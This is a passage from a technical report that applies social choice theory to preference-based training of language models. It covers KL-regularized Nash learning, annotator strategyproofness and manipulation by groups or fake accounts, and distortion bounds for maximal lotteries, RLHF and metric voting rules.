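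Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so each answer's probability is at least π_ref(a) · e^(−1/τ) and at most π_ref(a) · e^(1/τ). Every answer that the reference model can produce therefore keeps some probability, even one that all voters rank last. A Condorcet winner becomes certain only if it was certain already. At τ = 0.1, training can make an answer at most about 22,000 times as likely as before, so a long text whose initial probability is less than one in a trillion remains very unlikely.

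The table gives the equilibrium in percent for a reference model that returns each colour equally often.

| | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five voters (R, G, B) | 37, 27, 36 | 31, 5, 64 | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 100 |
| Eleven voters (R, G, B) | 35, 35, 30 | 52, 31, 17 | 65, 11, 24 | 64, 9, 27 |

The zeros at τ = 0.01 are rounded. With a heavy penalty, the policy stays near the reference model, so each answer beats the policy's output about as often as it beats the reference model's. This win rate is a Borda score weighted by the reference model. At τ = 1, the most likely answers are the Borda winners, R for the five voters and, very narrowly, G for the eleven. B becomes the five voters' most likely answer only when τ falls below 0.43. A penalized equilibrium is a compromise between the Borda rule and a maximal lottery, and τ determines which one it resembles.

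No opponent can raise its penalized win rate against the equilibrium policy above one half. An opponent that always returns a therefore wins at most ½ + τ · log(1/π_ref(a)) of ordinary comparisons, whereas a maximal policy would hold it to at most ½. If the reference policy chooses among ten colours with equal probability, the limit is 52 percent at τ = 0.01 and 73 percent at τ = 0.1. For a particular long text, the limit usually exceeds 100 percent, so it is uninformative.

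### Two answers and the 50 percent threshold

With two answers and an even-handed reference model, the fixed point has a simple solution. Write P for the share of voters who prefer a. The win rates of a and b against any mixture of the two differ by exactly P − ½, so

π(a)/π(b) = exp((P − ½)/τ).

The policy no longer jumps when P crosses one half. At τ = 0.01, raising a's support from 49 to 51 percent raises its probability from 27 to 73 percent. This is still steep, but an unpenalized policy would go from 0 to 100 percent.

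*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* proves a general version of this stability for a broad family of penalties. The same argument shows that, under the KL penalty, the policy reallocates at most ε/(2τ) of its probability if no vote share changes by more than ε. An error of one percentage point in the preference model can shift at most 5 percent of the policy's probability at τ = 0.1 and at most 50 percent at τ = 0.01.

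No single τ makes the output reproduce the division of opinion on every prompt. Matching a 60 percent majority requires a τ of about 0.247, and matching a 90 percent majority requires about 0.182. The closest to a general choice is 0.25, the value that the required τ approaches as the vote nears an even split.

| Voters who prefer a | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
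| Output at τ = 0.25 | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 83% | 88% |

The match is excellent when voters are closely divided but bad when they agree. When every voter prefers a, the policy still returns b 12 percent of the time. If a is a correct answer and b is a mistake, the good match on close questions doesn't make up for these errors.

The mismatch comes from combining the original payoff with the KL penalty. With the log-odds payoff, the odds of a become (P/(1 − P))^(1/τ), so τ = 1 matches every split. Keeping the original payoff but replacing the KL divergence with a penalty of ¼ · Σ π(a)² also makes the output equal P. Neither change reproduces first-choice shares in general once there are three answers.

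### Which axioms survive

*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proves that regularization improves the axiomatic properties of maximal lotteries, but that the Borda rule fails key axioms even when regularized. It concludes that developers should prefer practical algorithms based on maximal lotteries. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* reports that Korkmaz proves the equilibrium with a KL penalty satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, population consistency, a regularized form of Pareto optimality, and approximate strategyproofness.

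Most of these follow quickly from the fixed-point formula. For population consistency, suppose two groups of voters yield the same policy π with the same reference model and τ. The formula then holds for both groups' win rates against π. The pooled electorate's win rates are weighted averages of these, so the formula holds for them too, and the pooled electorate also yields π.

If every voter prefers a to b, then a has the higher win rate, so training raises a's probability relative to b's. This is weaker than ex post efficiency, since b keeps some probability and may remain more probable than a if it was sufficiently more probable under the reference model.

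Approximate strategyproofness comes from stability. One voter among a thousand can change each vote share by at most 0.1 percentage points, so at τ = 0.1 that voter can shift at most 0.5 percent of the output probability.

As with maximal lotteries, independence of irrelevant alternatives can hold only for the group's comparisons between lotteries. It can't hold for the odds between two answers, because those can depend on which other answers are available. For the five voters at τ = 0.1, B is 2.1 times as likely as R when G is available and 2.7 times as likely when it isn't.

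A large enough penalty can also fix a failure of monotonicity. In the earlier example, moving R from second to first place in one voter's ranking reduced R's probability in the maximal lottery from 78 to 64 percent. With an even-handed reference model and τ = 0.1, the same change raises R's probability from 44 to 52 percent. At τ = 0.01, it again lowers R's probability, from 76 to 65 percent.

| | No penalty | KL penalty |
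|---|---|---|
| Always a unique policy | No | Yes |
| Small changes in vote shares have small effects | No | Yes |
| Population consistency | Yes | Yes |
| Strategyproofness | No | Approximate |
| Monotonicity | No | Not when τ is small |
| Condorcet consistency | Yes | No |
| Ex post efficiency | Yes | No |
| Neutrality between answers | Yes | Only if the reference model is uniform |

The KL penalty adds stability, but the policy no longer follows majority rule exactly or excludes answers that nobody wants. Whether regularization is an improvement therefore depends on which of these properties matter to the developer.

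The case against the regularized Borda rule is stronger. Halpern and colleagues show that under RLHF with a KL penalty, the ratio of an answer's probability to its probability under the reference model increases with its Borda score. With a uniform reference model, the policy for the five voters therefore gives R a higher probability than B at every τ, and a smaller τ widens the gap. In the penalized game, by contrast, the Condorcet winner becomes the most likely answer once τ is small enough.

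*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* notes that these guarantees don't generally hold for strongly convex penalties other than the KL penalty. For example, some of those penalties can reduce an answer's probability to zero, which the KL penalty can't.

### The reference model as a head start

The final row of the table matters most for contested questions. A reference model that favours some answers breaks neutrality. With two answers, b becomes more likely than a only if

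P(b beats a) > ½ + τ · log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)).

In voting terms, the reference model imposes a supermajority requirement on responses it produces less often. Suppose the reference model produces a 99 times as often as b. At τ = 0.01, b needs 55 percent of the vote to become as likely as a. At τ = 0.1 it needs 96 percent, and at τ = 0.11 even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

Under RLHF, b would need only 61 percent of the vote at the same τ of 0.1, because RLHF scores can grow without limit as the vote approaches unanimity. Copying a penalty weight from RLHF into Nash learning can therefore leave the policy much closer to the reference model than the developer intended.

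The head start also applies to groups of texts. If voters care only about which side a text takes, the two sides behave like two answers whose initial weights are the total probabilities of their texts. The low probability of any one long text then doesn't matter, but an overall tilt towards one side still matters.

That tilt comes from the people who wrote the pretraining text and the developers who tuned the reference model. The annotators still have equal votes among themselves, but they vote on how far to change a distribution that others supplied. This is easy to defend where the reference model mainly encodes grammar and basic competence, since no developer wants annotators to vote on every nonsensical string. It is much harder to defend on a disputed political question, where 60 percent of annotators may prefer one answer and the model may still give the other more often, merely because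 it was more common in the training data.

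## Annotators who misreport their preferences

Among anonymous and ex post efficient rules, only random dictatorship guarantees that no voter gains by lying. Under every other rule in this report, some voters can gain on some profiles. The rules differ in how much a voter can gain and in how many voters must lie together to gain.

### What counts as a gain

A voter's ranking is enough to determine whether a lie helped them when a rule picks a single winner, but it may not be when the rule returns a lottery. Suppose a voter ranks the answers b, a, c, and a lie replaces a guaranteed a with a lottery that returns b 40 percent of the time, a 50 percent and c 10 percent. The ranking alone isn't enough to determine whether the voter is better off.

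Theorists therefore need a way to extend rankings of alternatives to rankings of lotteries, and they usually use *stochastic dominance*. Lottery p dominates lottery q for a voter if, for every k, p is at least as likely as q to return one of the voter's top k answers, and for some k it is more likely. In the example, the lie raises the chance of the first choice from 0 to 40 percent but lowers the chance of getting one of the top two from 100 to 90 percent, so neither lottery dominates the other.

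Expected utility leads to the same test. If the voter ranks the answers x₁, x₂, …, xₘ, the expected utility of p is

u(xₘ) + Σ (u(xₖ) − u(xₖ₊₁)) · p(x₁, …, xₖ), with the sum over k from 1 to m − 1,

where p(x₁, …, xₖ) is the chance that p returns one of the top k answers. The ranking tells us that every utility gap is positive but not how large it is. So p dominates q exactly when p has the higher expected utility under every utility assignment that fits the ranking.

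Strategyproofness has two natural definitions because many pairs of lotteries are incomparable. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, call a rule *strongly strategyproof* if the lottery a voter gets by reporting honestly equals or dominates every lottery the voter could get by lying. Gibbard used this strict version. A rule is *weakly strategyproof* if no lie produces a lottery that dominates the honest one.

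### One lie under six rules

Kim and colleagues give a profile in which voters can gain by lying under the Borda rule. From best to worst, 30 percent of voters rank the answers a, b, c; 45 percent rank them b, a, c; and 25 percent rank them c, a, b. Answer a is the Condorcet winner, with 55 percent against b and 75 percent against c. Suppose the second group instead reports b, c, a. The only pairwise result that changes is a's share against c, which falls from 75 to 30 percent.

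The table gives the probabilities of a, b and c in rounded percentages. The last column shows how large the group's utility gap between b and a must be, as a multiple of its gap between a and c, for the lie to benefit the group. The penalized game uses a reference model that returns each answer equally often.

| | Honest | After the lie | Lie pays if the ratio exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization (Borda) | 100, 0, 0 | 0, 100, 0 | 0 |
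| Maximal lottery | 100, 0, 0 | 50, 40, 10 | 0.25 |
| Rule based on caps | 44, 36, 20 | 30, 45, 25 | 0.56 |
| Nash learning with KL penalty, τ = 0.1 | 59, 37, 4 | 31, 50, 19 | 1.2 |
| Preference matching | 46, 40, 14 | 27, 43, 31 | 5.3 |
| Random dictatorship | 30, 45, 25 | 30, 45, 25 | Never |

Under the Borda rule, misreporting lowers the sum of a's win rates from 1.30 to 0.85 and leaves b's at 1.20, so b wins. The group is certain to get its favourite, so it gains regardless of its utilities.

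The lie creates a cycle in which answer a beats b by a margin of 0.1, b beats c by 0.5, and c beats a by 0.4. For these margins, the earlier formula for three-way cycles shows that the maximal lottery picks a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The group gains 0.4 times its utility gap between b and a and loses 0.1 times its gap between a and c, so the lie benefits the group if the gap between b and a is more than a quarter of the gap between a and c.

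Preference matching discourages this lie because placing c above a raises c's score, and c gains most of the probability that a loses. Under the rule based on caps, however, lying raises the second group's chance of getting b from 36 percent to 45 percent, which is exactly their share of the population.

These lies are told by a group, whereas strategyproofness concerns one voter at a time. Under the Borda rule, b wins once more than 10 percent of the population lies, which is less than a quarter of the group. Under the maximal lottery, the outcome doesn't change until more than 25 percent of the population lies, which is more than half of the group.

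Lying is also risky if others lie. Suppose the first group fears that b will win and reports a, c, b. With both lies, c beats a with 70 percent of the vote and b with 55 percent. The Borda rule and the maximal lottery then both return c with certainty, although 75 percent of voters actually rank it last.

### Weaker standards for maximal lotteries

The lie in the example doesn't violate weak strategyproofness, since it could lower the expected utility of some members of the group, but other lies do. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) gives an example with five voters. Two rank the answers a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, a, b. The maximal lottery returns a with probability 3/5 and b and c with probability 1/5 each. If one of the voters who rank a last reports c, a, b instead, c gets 3/5 and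 a and b get 1/5 each. The lie moves a probability of 2/5 from the voter's worst answer to their second choice, which raises their expected utility under any utilities that match their ranking.

Replacing maximal lotteries with another rule based on margins wouldn't solve the problem. Brandt and Lederer prove that with five or more alternatives, no neutral rule that depends only on the margins, counted in votes, can be both weakly strategyproof and ex post efficient. The theorem doesn't cover the rule based on caps, because that rule depends on vote shares, and adding two voters with opposite rankings moves the shares closer to 50 percent while leaving every margin unchanged.

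That rule fails the weak standard anyway, even with three voters. Suppose their rankings are b > c > d > a, b > c > a > d, and a > d > b > c. The caps give b a probability of 1/2, a and d 1/4 each, and c zero. If the first voter instead reports c > b > a > d, c gets 1/4 and d gets zero, so that voter has exchanged a 1/4 chance of their third choice for a 1/4 chance of their second.

Relaxing efficiency slightly does help. One of Brandt and Lederer's rules returns a Condorcet winner with certainty if there is one. Otherwise it makes each answer's probability proportional to the number of majority contests the answer wins, raised to a power k. This rule is weakly strategyproof, and if everyone ranks one answer below another, a large enough k makes the lower answer's probability as small as desired. Language models rarely give an answer exactly zero probability, so the loss of efficiency would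 matter little to a developer. In the 30–45–25 profile, the second group's lie would replace a guaranteed a with an equal chance of all three answers. Anyone in that group who prefers b to a by more than they prefer a to c would still benefit from the lie, so weak strategyproofness doesn't remove every incentive to misreport.

*Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* shows that Condorcet-consistent rules would fail the strong standard even if it ignored implausible utilities. Suppose the developer knows exactly how much utility every voter attaches to a first choice, a second choice and so on, and these values are the same for everyone. With at least four alternatives and five, seven, or nine or more voters, every Condorcet-consistent rule still gives some voter a reason to lie on some profile.

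In *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker (2018) compare versions of maximal lotteries that use only the winner of each pair with versions that use the size of each margin. They find that the versions using margin sizes are the only Pareto-efficient ones but are also among the most manipulable.

### When a Condorcet winner protects against lying

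Suppose x is the Condorcet winner when everyone is honest, and some voters who all prefer y to x lie to get y elected. Their honest votes already count for y against x, so lying can't raise y's share. Since x still beats y, y can't become the Condorcet winner. Therefore, if the honest and reported profiles both have a Condorcet winner, the liars can't all gain, however many there are.

*Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) shows that if the number of voters is odd and every allowed profile has a Condorcet winner, the only strategyproof rules under which every alternative can win are dictatorships, the rule that picks the Condorcet winner, and random mixtures of these.

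In practice, nobody can stop voters from creating a cycle by misreporting their preferences, which is how the 45 percent group succeeded. With an odd number of voters, a single liar can create such a cycle only if the Condorcet winner wins one of its contests by a single vote. Even then, the maximal lottery after the lie is at least as likely to return an answer the liar likes less than the Condorcet winner as one they like more. Brandt and colleagues list this protection as a weak form of strategyproofness.

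Let B be the new lottery's chance of returning an answer the liar prefers to the Condorcet winner x, and W its chance of returning a worse one.

1. On the honest ballots, x beats every other answer by at least one vote, so the new lottery's expected margin against x is at most −(B + W) votes.
2. The liar's honest ballot already favours the better answers over x. A lie can only reverse the contests between x and the worse answers, which adds at most 2W.
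3. The expected margin on the reported ballots is therefore at most W − B. A maximal lottery never has a negative expected margin, so W must be at least B.

An annotator can still gain by misreporting if they care much more about the better answer than the worse one. The argument also fails for coalitions. In the 30–45–25 profile, B was 0.4 and W was only 0.1.

### How far one labeller can shift a policy

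Rankings don't record how strongly people feel, but some training methods estimate it, so labellers can lie about that too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that fit a separate reward function for each labeller. A labeller's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Each labeller wants the final policy to score well under their true weights, and lies by labelling as though they had different weights.

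In a simple example, two labellers judge answers on two features, detail and warmth. The first cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Answer a scores 1/2 on both features, while b scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. A developer who adds up the rewards gets 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so the policy returns a. If the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, a's total falls to 1/2 while b's stays at 3/4, so the policy returns b. The first labeller's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 1/2 to 0.

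In a second example, one labeller can ruin the policy for a large group by lying. Everyone else mildly wants a feature that only answer a has. The liar slightly prefers answer b, which also has a lot of a second feature that nobody cares about. By claiming to care intensely about this second feature, the liar can outweigh all the others combined and make the policy return b, which is worthless to them.

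This attack works because the developer adds up individually estimated rewards, and the liar can report a much stronger preference than anyone else. Standard RLHF pools the labels instead, so one labeller among a thousand equally active ones can barely change the vote shares, and the KL penalty limits the effect on the policy. The example is therefore a strong warning about methods that estimate a reward for each person, but a much weaker one about standard RLHF.

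Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best achievable average reward. The proof reduces training to voting and applies Gibbard's general theorem. The worst case resembles the earlier example of a hundred voters with different favourites but the same second choice. The loss in average reward is much smaller when many people share a favourite.

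### Taking the median

Their own method, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, accepts a small incentive to lie. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains a labeller's choices.) It has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's feature weights from that labeller's own comparisons.
2. Build a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers, for every combination of plausible weights.
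4. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

A median gives labellers no reason to exaggerate. A labeller whose weight is above the median can't raise the median by reporting a higher weight, and reporting a lower one can only move the median further from their true weight. The proof also assumes that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently. Under that assumption, and with exact weights, the best policy pushes each feature to its maximum or minimum according to the sign of its median weight, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. The two-labeller example breaks this assumption because the policy can add detail only by giving up warmth.

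With estimated weights, the possible gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per labeller. Quadrupling the comparisons halves this bound. If everyone is honest, the stated bound on the policy's shortfall from the best average reward has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n), where k is the number of labellers. Ignoring constants, with 100 labellers and 10 features, each labeller would need to make a million comparisons for the second part to be as small as the first.

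The claim that the method approaches the best policy as labellers are added is also wrong in general. The claim relies on the median weight approaching the average weight, which can fail when opinions are skewed. Suppose 60 percent of labellers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40 percent give it a weight of 4. The average is 1, so the policy with the highest average reward includes as much of the feature as possible. The median is −1, so the method removes the feature, no matter how many labellers take part. The method resists lying because it ignores how strongly the minority feels, even when those feelings are genuine.

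Other researchers have proposed paying labellers in ways that make honesty profitable, often by adapting auction rules. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many real applications.

### Limiting what a group can achieve

Kim and colleagues aim for a different guarantee, *population-bounded manipulability*. If voters with the same favourite make up a fraction w of the population, then however they misreport, their favourite's probability must be at most γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. A group smaller than the whole population therefore cannot make its favourite certain.

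Maximal lotteries fail this condition. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, three groups make up 34.3, 32.3 and 33.3 percent of the population and favour answers a, b and c respectively. Each group is evenly split between the other two answers, so a is a narrow Condorcet winner and gets probability 1. If everyone in the third group then claims to prefer b to a, the maximal lottery returns c, that group's favourite, 94 percent of the time.

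The rule based on caps satisfies the condition with both constants equal to 1/2. The group already ranks its favourite first, so lying can't raise that answer's cap u. The other caps must sum to at least 1 − w, because the remaining voters still rank their own favourites first. The favourite's probability is therefore at most

u / (u + 1 − w) ≤ (1 + w)/2.

The simpler bound on the right is weak for small groups, since it allows 1 percent of voters to get their favourite 50.5 percent of the time. The bound on the left is more useful, since with a cap of 5 percent on the favourite, the same voters can get their favourite at most 4.8 percent of the time. Both bounds cover only the first choice, so they do not rule out the three-voter lie described earlier, which exchanged a third choice for a second.

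In the test with 20 films, Kim and colleagues measured the average amount that a group's lie added to the probability of its favourite.

| | Average gain |
|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.0611 |
| Nash learning | 0.0124 |
| Rule based on caps, β = 1 | 0.0009 |

Unpenalized RLHF always returns one film, so a lie either succeeds completely or fails. If every group counts equally, an average of 0.0611 means about one lie in sixteen succeeded. The rule based on caps did better than both alternatives for β up to 10. A larger β concentrates the policy on one film, so a small change in the votes can switch the winner.

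### Who would lie

These results describe what annotators could achieve by lying if they knew how everyone else would vote, which paid annotators rarely do. Halpern and colleagues note that a small set of evaluators provides a sparse set of comparisons. In the 30–45–25 profile, an annotator who favours b needs to lie only when comparing a with c, but they would have to know that b is also a possible answer, that a is its main rival, and that enough other people will tell the same lie.

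Annotators probably also lack a motive to misreport. Most work for pay and have little personal stake in which of two summaries a model ranks higher. If the developer checks their labels against other people's, annotators who lie strategically may lose work. Bad labels seem more likely to come from carelessness than from strategy.

Annotators may misreport their preferences on political and religious questions. Kleine Buening and colleagues worry about those who do so to amplify views they share. These annotators don't need to know how others voted. They can mark every answer that favours their side as better, even if they think it is badly argued or false, and a reward model may generalize the pattern to new prompts. Their influence depends on how many people label similar prompts. One annotator in a thousand has little influence overall but a lot on a topic that only three people labelled.

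Users who rate answers in a public product have more opportunity to misreport their preferences, because they can choose their own prompts, return to the same topic repeatedly and organize with others. Some also have a clear motive, such as getting a chatbot to recommend their company's products or raising their own model's rank on a public leaderboard.

Annotators may also open many accounts. Strategyproofness does not protect against this because it assumes one ballot per voter. Under random dictatorship, someone who controls 1 percent of the ballots controls 1 percent of the output. Under majority rule, fake ballots have no effect until they change the winner of a contest. They can overturn a 60 percent majority once they exceed a sixth of all ballots, and a 51 percent majority once they exceed about 2 percent. A developer who collects feedback from the public therefore needs to verify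 who is voting, whichever rule the training follows.

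## Average satisfaction when only comparisons are seen

A comparison shows which answer a voter prefers, but not by how much. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer b to a, the other 40 percent prefer a to b, and all of them value their less preferred answer at 0. In one population, the majority values b at 0.1 and the minority values a at 1, so the average utility is 0.4 for a and 0.06 for b. In a second population, the majority values b at 1 and the minority values a at 0.1, so the averages are 0.04 for a and 0.6 for b. If voters always choose the answer they prefer, both populations produce the same comparisons, and any training method that uses only these comparisons must return the same policy for both. A maximal lottery always returns b, which maximizes average utility in the second population but achieves only 15 percent of the maximum in the first.

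*Distortion* measures how bad such mistakes can be. It is the largest value, over all populations, of the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the rule delivers. A perfect rule would have a distortion of 1. In the first population the ratio is 6.7, and it grows without limit as the majority's 0.1 shrinks towards zero, so the maximal lottery's distortion is infinite.

Majority rule can still fail when each voter's utilities must add up to one, as economists often require. If a hundred voters have different favourites, all rank d second, and each values only their favourite, the maximal lottery always returns d, which is worth nothing to anyone. Ghasemi and colleagues report that, under this requirement, the best possible distortion for m alternatives grows like m² for rules that pick a single winner and like √m for lotteries.

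### Noise that reveals intensity

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) obtains much better guarantees by assuming that voters' choices are noisy. Each voter has utilities u between 0 and 1 and chooses x over y with probability σ(η · (u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. The *inverse temperature* η (unrelated to the step size in Nash learning) is the same for everyone. When η is high, voters nearly always choose the answer they value more. The Bradley–Terry model describes each voter separately, so the population as a whole needn't fit it.

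Voters who barely care now choose almost at random, so their preferences have less effect on the vote shares. With η = 4.6, the majority in the first population chooses b only 61 percent of the time, while the minority chooses a 99 percent of the time. Answer a therefore wins 63 percent of comparisons, and the maximal lottery returns a. In the second population, b wins 75 percent of comparisons, and the lottery returns b.

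The small retest described earlier gives this assumption some support, since people repeated their strong verdicts more often than their slight ones. But if the model uses the same η for every annotator, an annotator with a mild preference who always reads closely looks the same in the data as one who cares intensely, and an annotator with a strong preference who clicks carelessly looks indifferent.

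### The guarantee for maximal lotteries

The proof replaces the curve σ with straight lines. Write U(x) for the average utility of x, and c for σ(η) − ½.

1. If a voter prefers x to y, the chance of choosing x exceeds ½ by at most η/4 times the utility gap, because the curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4.
2. If the voter prefers y, the chance of choosing x falls below ½ by at least c times the gap.
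3. Since c is at most η/4, the chance minus ½ is at most (η/4) · u(x) − c · u(y) in both cases. Averaging over voters gives P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ (η/4) · U(x) − c · U(y).
4. Now draw x from the maximal lottery π, and let y be the answer with the highest average utility. No answer beats a maximal lottery in expectation, so the left side averages at least zero. Hence c · U(y) ≤ (η/4) · U(π).

The distortion is therefore at most η/(4c), which is close to η/2 when η is large.

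No rule can guarantee a lower ratio if each voter supplies only one comparison. Suppose again that η = 4.6, and that 19 percent of voters value answer a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 81 percent value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Voters then split almost evenly on every pair, and a small adjustment to the group sizes makes the split exact. The data then contain no information about which answer is a, so with many answers any rule will almost always choose a different one. After the adjustment, the average utility of a is 0.187, against 0.081 for the others, a ratio of 2.3. Lowering 0.1 toward 0 and rebalancing the groups raises the ratio to η/(4c) in the limit.

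If each voter supplies several comparisons, a rule could look for patterns within one person's choices. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any rule that gives at most a 1/m chance to an answer that loses every majority vote.

Standard reward maximization does worse. The Borda winner is only guaranteed to match or beat the best answer's win rate against an average opponent, so the proof has to compare the two answers through that opponent. This comparison uses the inequality twice, which squares the bound. The true distortion of the Borda rule is at least about η for large η and at most of order η², and the gap remains open. The table gives values calculated from the formulas.

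| Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | η | Maximal lottery | Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.55 to 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 to 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 5.15 to 11.97 |

The guarantees weaken as voters become more consistent, because consistent choices reveal less about intensity.

Proportional rules have no such guarantee when there are many answers. Suppose every voter values a at 1 and each of 9,900 other answers at 0. With η = 4.6, a wins 99 percent of its comparisons, so the maximal lottery always returns a. Preference matching returns a only 1 percent of the time. Random dictatorship also returns a only 1 percent of the time if voters name their favourites with the same noise, but it would always return a if they named them without error.

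"Worst case" means that we may pick the population after fixing the rule. The bound for maximal lotteries holds for any utilities between 0 and 1, any number of answers and any choice of comparison pairs, given unlimited data. It doesn't show which rule does better in a typical population. It also covers only the average, and a policy can achieve the highest possible average while giving some voters nothing. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies guarantees for separate groups of users.

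The ratio also depends on the zero point. Adding 0.5 to every utility in the 19 and 81 percent example would cut the ratio from 2.3 to 1.2 without changing anyone's choices. A distortion of 2.34 is alarming if zero utility means a useless answer, but much less so if it means an adequate one.

### Distortion near a reference model

Gölz and colleagues also consider training that must stay near a reference model. They limit the KL divergence from that model and compare each method with the best policy within the limit. The bound for Nash learning doesn't change. Its equilibrium policy doesn't lose to any policy within the limit, including the best one, so the last step of the proof still holds.

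RLHF's performance can worsen exponentially as η grows. Suppose η = 4.6 and 4 percent of voters value b at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 96 percent value c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0. Voters prefer a to b in 69 percent of comparisons. But b beats c in 4.9 percent of comparisons, while a beats c in only 4.4 percent, because the few voters who value b almost always choose it over c. If the developer mostly collects comparisons with c, the reward model scores b above a.

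This would do no harm if the policy could return c. But suppose the reference model almost never produces c and returns a and b equally often, and the KL limit lets the policy move freely only between a and b. RLHF then returns b, with an average utility of 0.04, while Nash learning returns a, with an average of 0.19. At η = 10, a similar example gives a ratio above 200. If the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded at any η.

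The example requires the compared responses to come from a very different distribution than the reference model's. But developers often sample these responses from a model close to the reference model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two distributions match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse RLHF with clipped rewards in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* and call it "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the subtitle. The exponential result is therefore better evidence against using mismatched data than against RLHF in general.

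Developers normally use a penalty of fixed weight rather than a fixed limit. The guarantee for the regularized equilibrium then covers only policies that are no further from the reference model than the equilibrium is. Under a heavy penalty, this guarantee is easy to meet, since a policy identical to the reference model would meet it perfectly.

### Utilities as distances

Other research places voters and answers in a common space and uses the distance between them to measure a voter's dissatisfaction with an answer. Voters always rank closer answers higher. Distortion is now the average distance under the rule divided by the lowest possible average distance, in the worst case over all arrangements that fit the rankings. Distances obey the triangle inequality, which limits how much the strength of preferences can vary between arrangements that fit the same rankings.

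Random dictatorship has a distortion of at most 3. Let x be the best answer, and suppose the rule draws voter i. The distance from another voter j to i's favourite is at most the length of the path from j to x, then to i, then to the favourite. The last step is no longer than the distance from i to x, because i likes the favourite at least as much as x. On average, each of the three steps is therefore no longer than the average distance from a voter to x. For n voters, the exact distortion is 3 − 2/n.

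Maximal lotteries also have a distortion of 3, but the two rules perform badly in different cases. In the first example below, 49 of 100 voters stand at a, while 51 stand midway between a and b and narrowly prefer b. In the second, 99 voters stand at a, and one stands midway between a and b and prefers b.

| Cost relative to the best answer | Random dictatorship | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 51 lukewarm voters for b | 1.98 | 2.92 |
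| One lukewarm voter for b | 2.98 | 1 |

This difference suggests combining them. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, report that a 2024 rule was the first to achieve a metric distortion below 3, reaching 2.753. It mixed maximal lotteries with a version of random dictatorship that draws a voter but restricts which alternatives that voter can choose.

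*An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026) and *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (2026) independently reached a distortion of 2.5 by tossing a fair coin to choose between a maximal lottery and a *veto lottery*. In the veto lottery, each answer starts with a score equal to its number of first choices. Voters then steadily reduce the score of whichever remaining answer they like least, and an answer's probability is proportional to its average score during the process. The second paper also proves that no mixture of this kind can achieve a distortion below 2.5.

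The best current rules change the margin game instead of mixing two rules. In the margin game, each player draws one answer. In the game for a *stable k-lottery*, one player draws k answers from a lottery, the other picks a single challenger, and a random voter chooses a favourite from all of these answers. With k = 1 this gives a maximal lottery. For our five voters, B's probability is 100 percent at k = 1, 80 percent at k = 2 and 68 percent at k = 3, and it approaches random dictatorship's 60 percent as k grows, with R getting the rest in each case.

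Stable lotteries have a distortion of 7/3 for k = 2 and k = 3. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026) shows that drawing k at random achieves a distortion of 2.1441, and that no rule of this type can get below 2.136. Cai and colleagues replace the number of draws with a more flexible function and reach 2.1248. No lottery can guarantee less than 2.11264, so little room for improvement remains.

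These gains require more than pairwise comparisons. No rule based only on pairwise vote shares can get below 3, so maximal lotteries are optimal for ordinary comparison data. The stable lottery with k = 2 requires data on how often each answer is the favourite among three, which a developer could collect with best-of-three questions.

An average over draws can also hide a terrible single answer, and each user of a language model receives only one draw. In the second example above, random dictatorship returns b one time in a hundred, and b's average distance from the voters is 199 times that of a. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every answer a maximal lottery might return, this distance is less than 8.124 times that of the best answer. This bound is a strong argument for maximal lotteries where a bad answer could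 do harm.

Distances may be a poor model of opinions about text, though. Gölz and colleagues object that if one person likes both x and y and another likes x, the triangle inequality forces the second person to like y fairly well too. For example, if one person enjoys both a joke and a lecture as an answer, the model doesn't allow someone else to love the joke and hate the lecture. Cai, Frank and colleagues defend the model as a demanding test of whether a rule behaves sensibly, rather than as a description of real preferences.

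### A poor compromise

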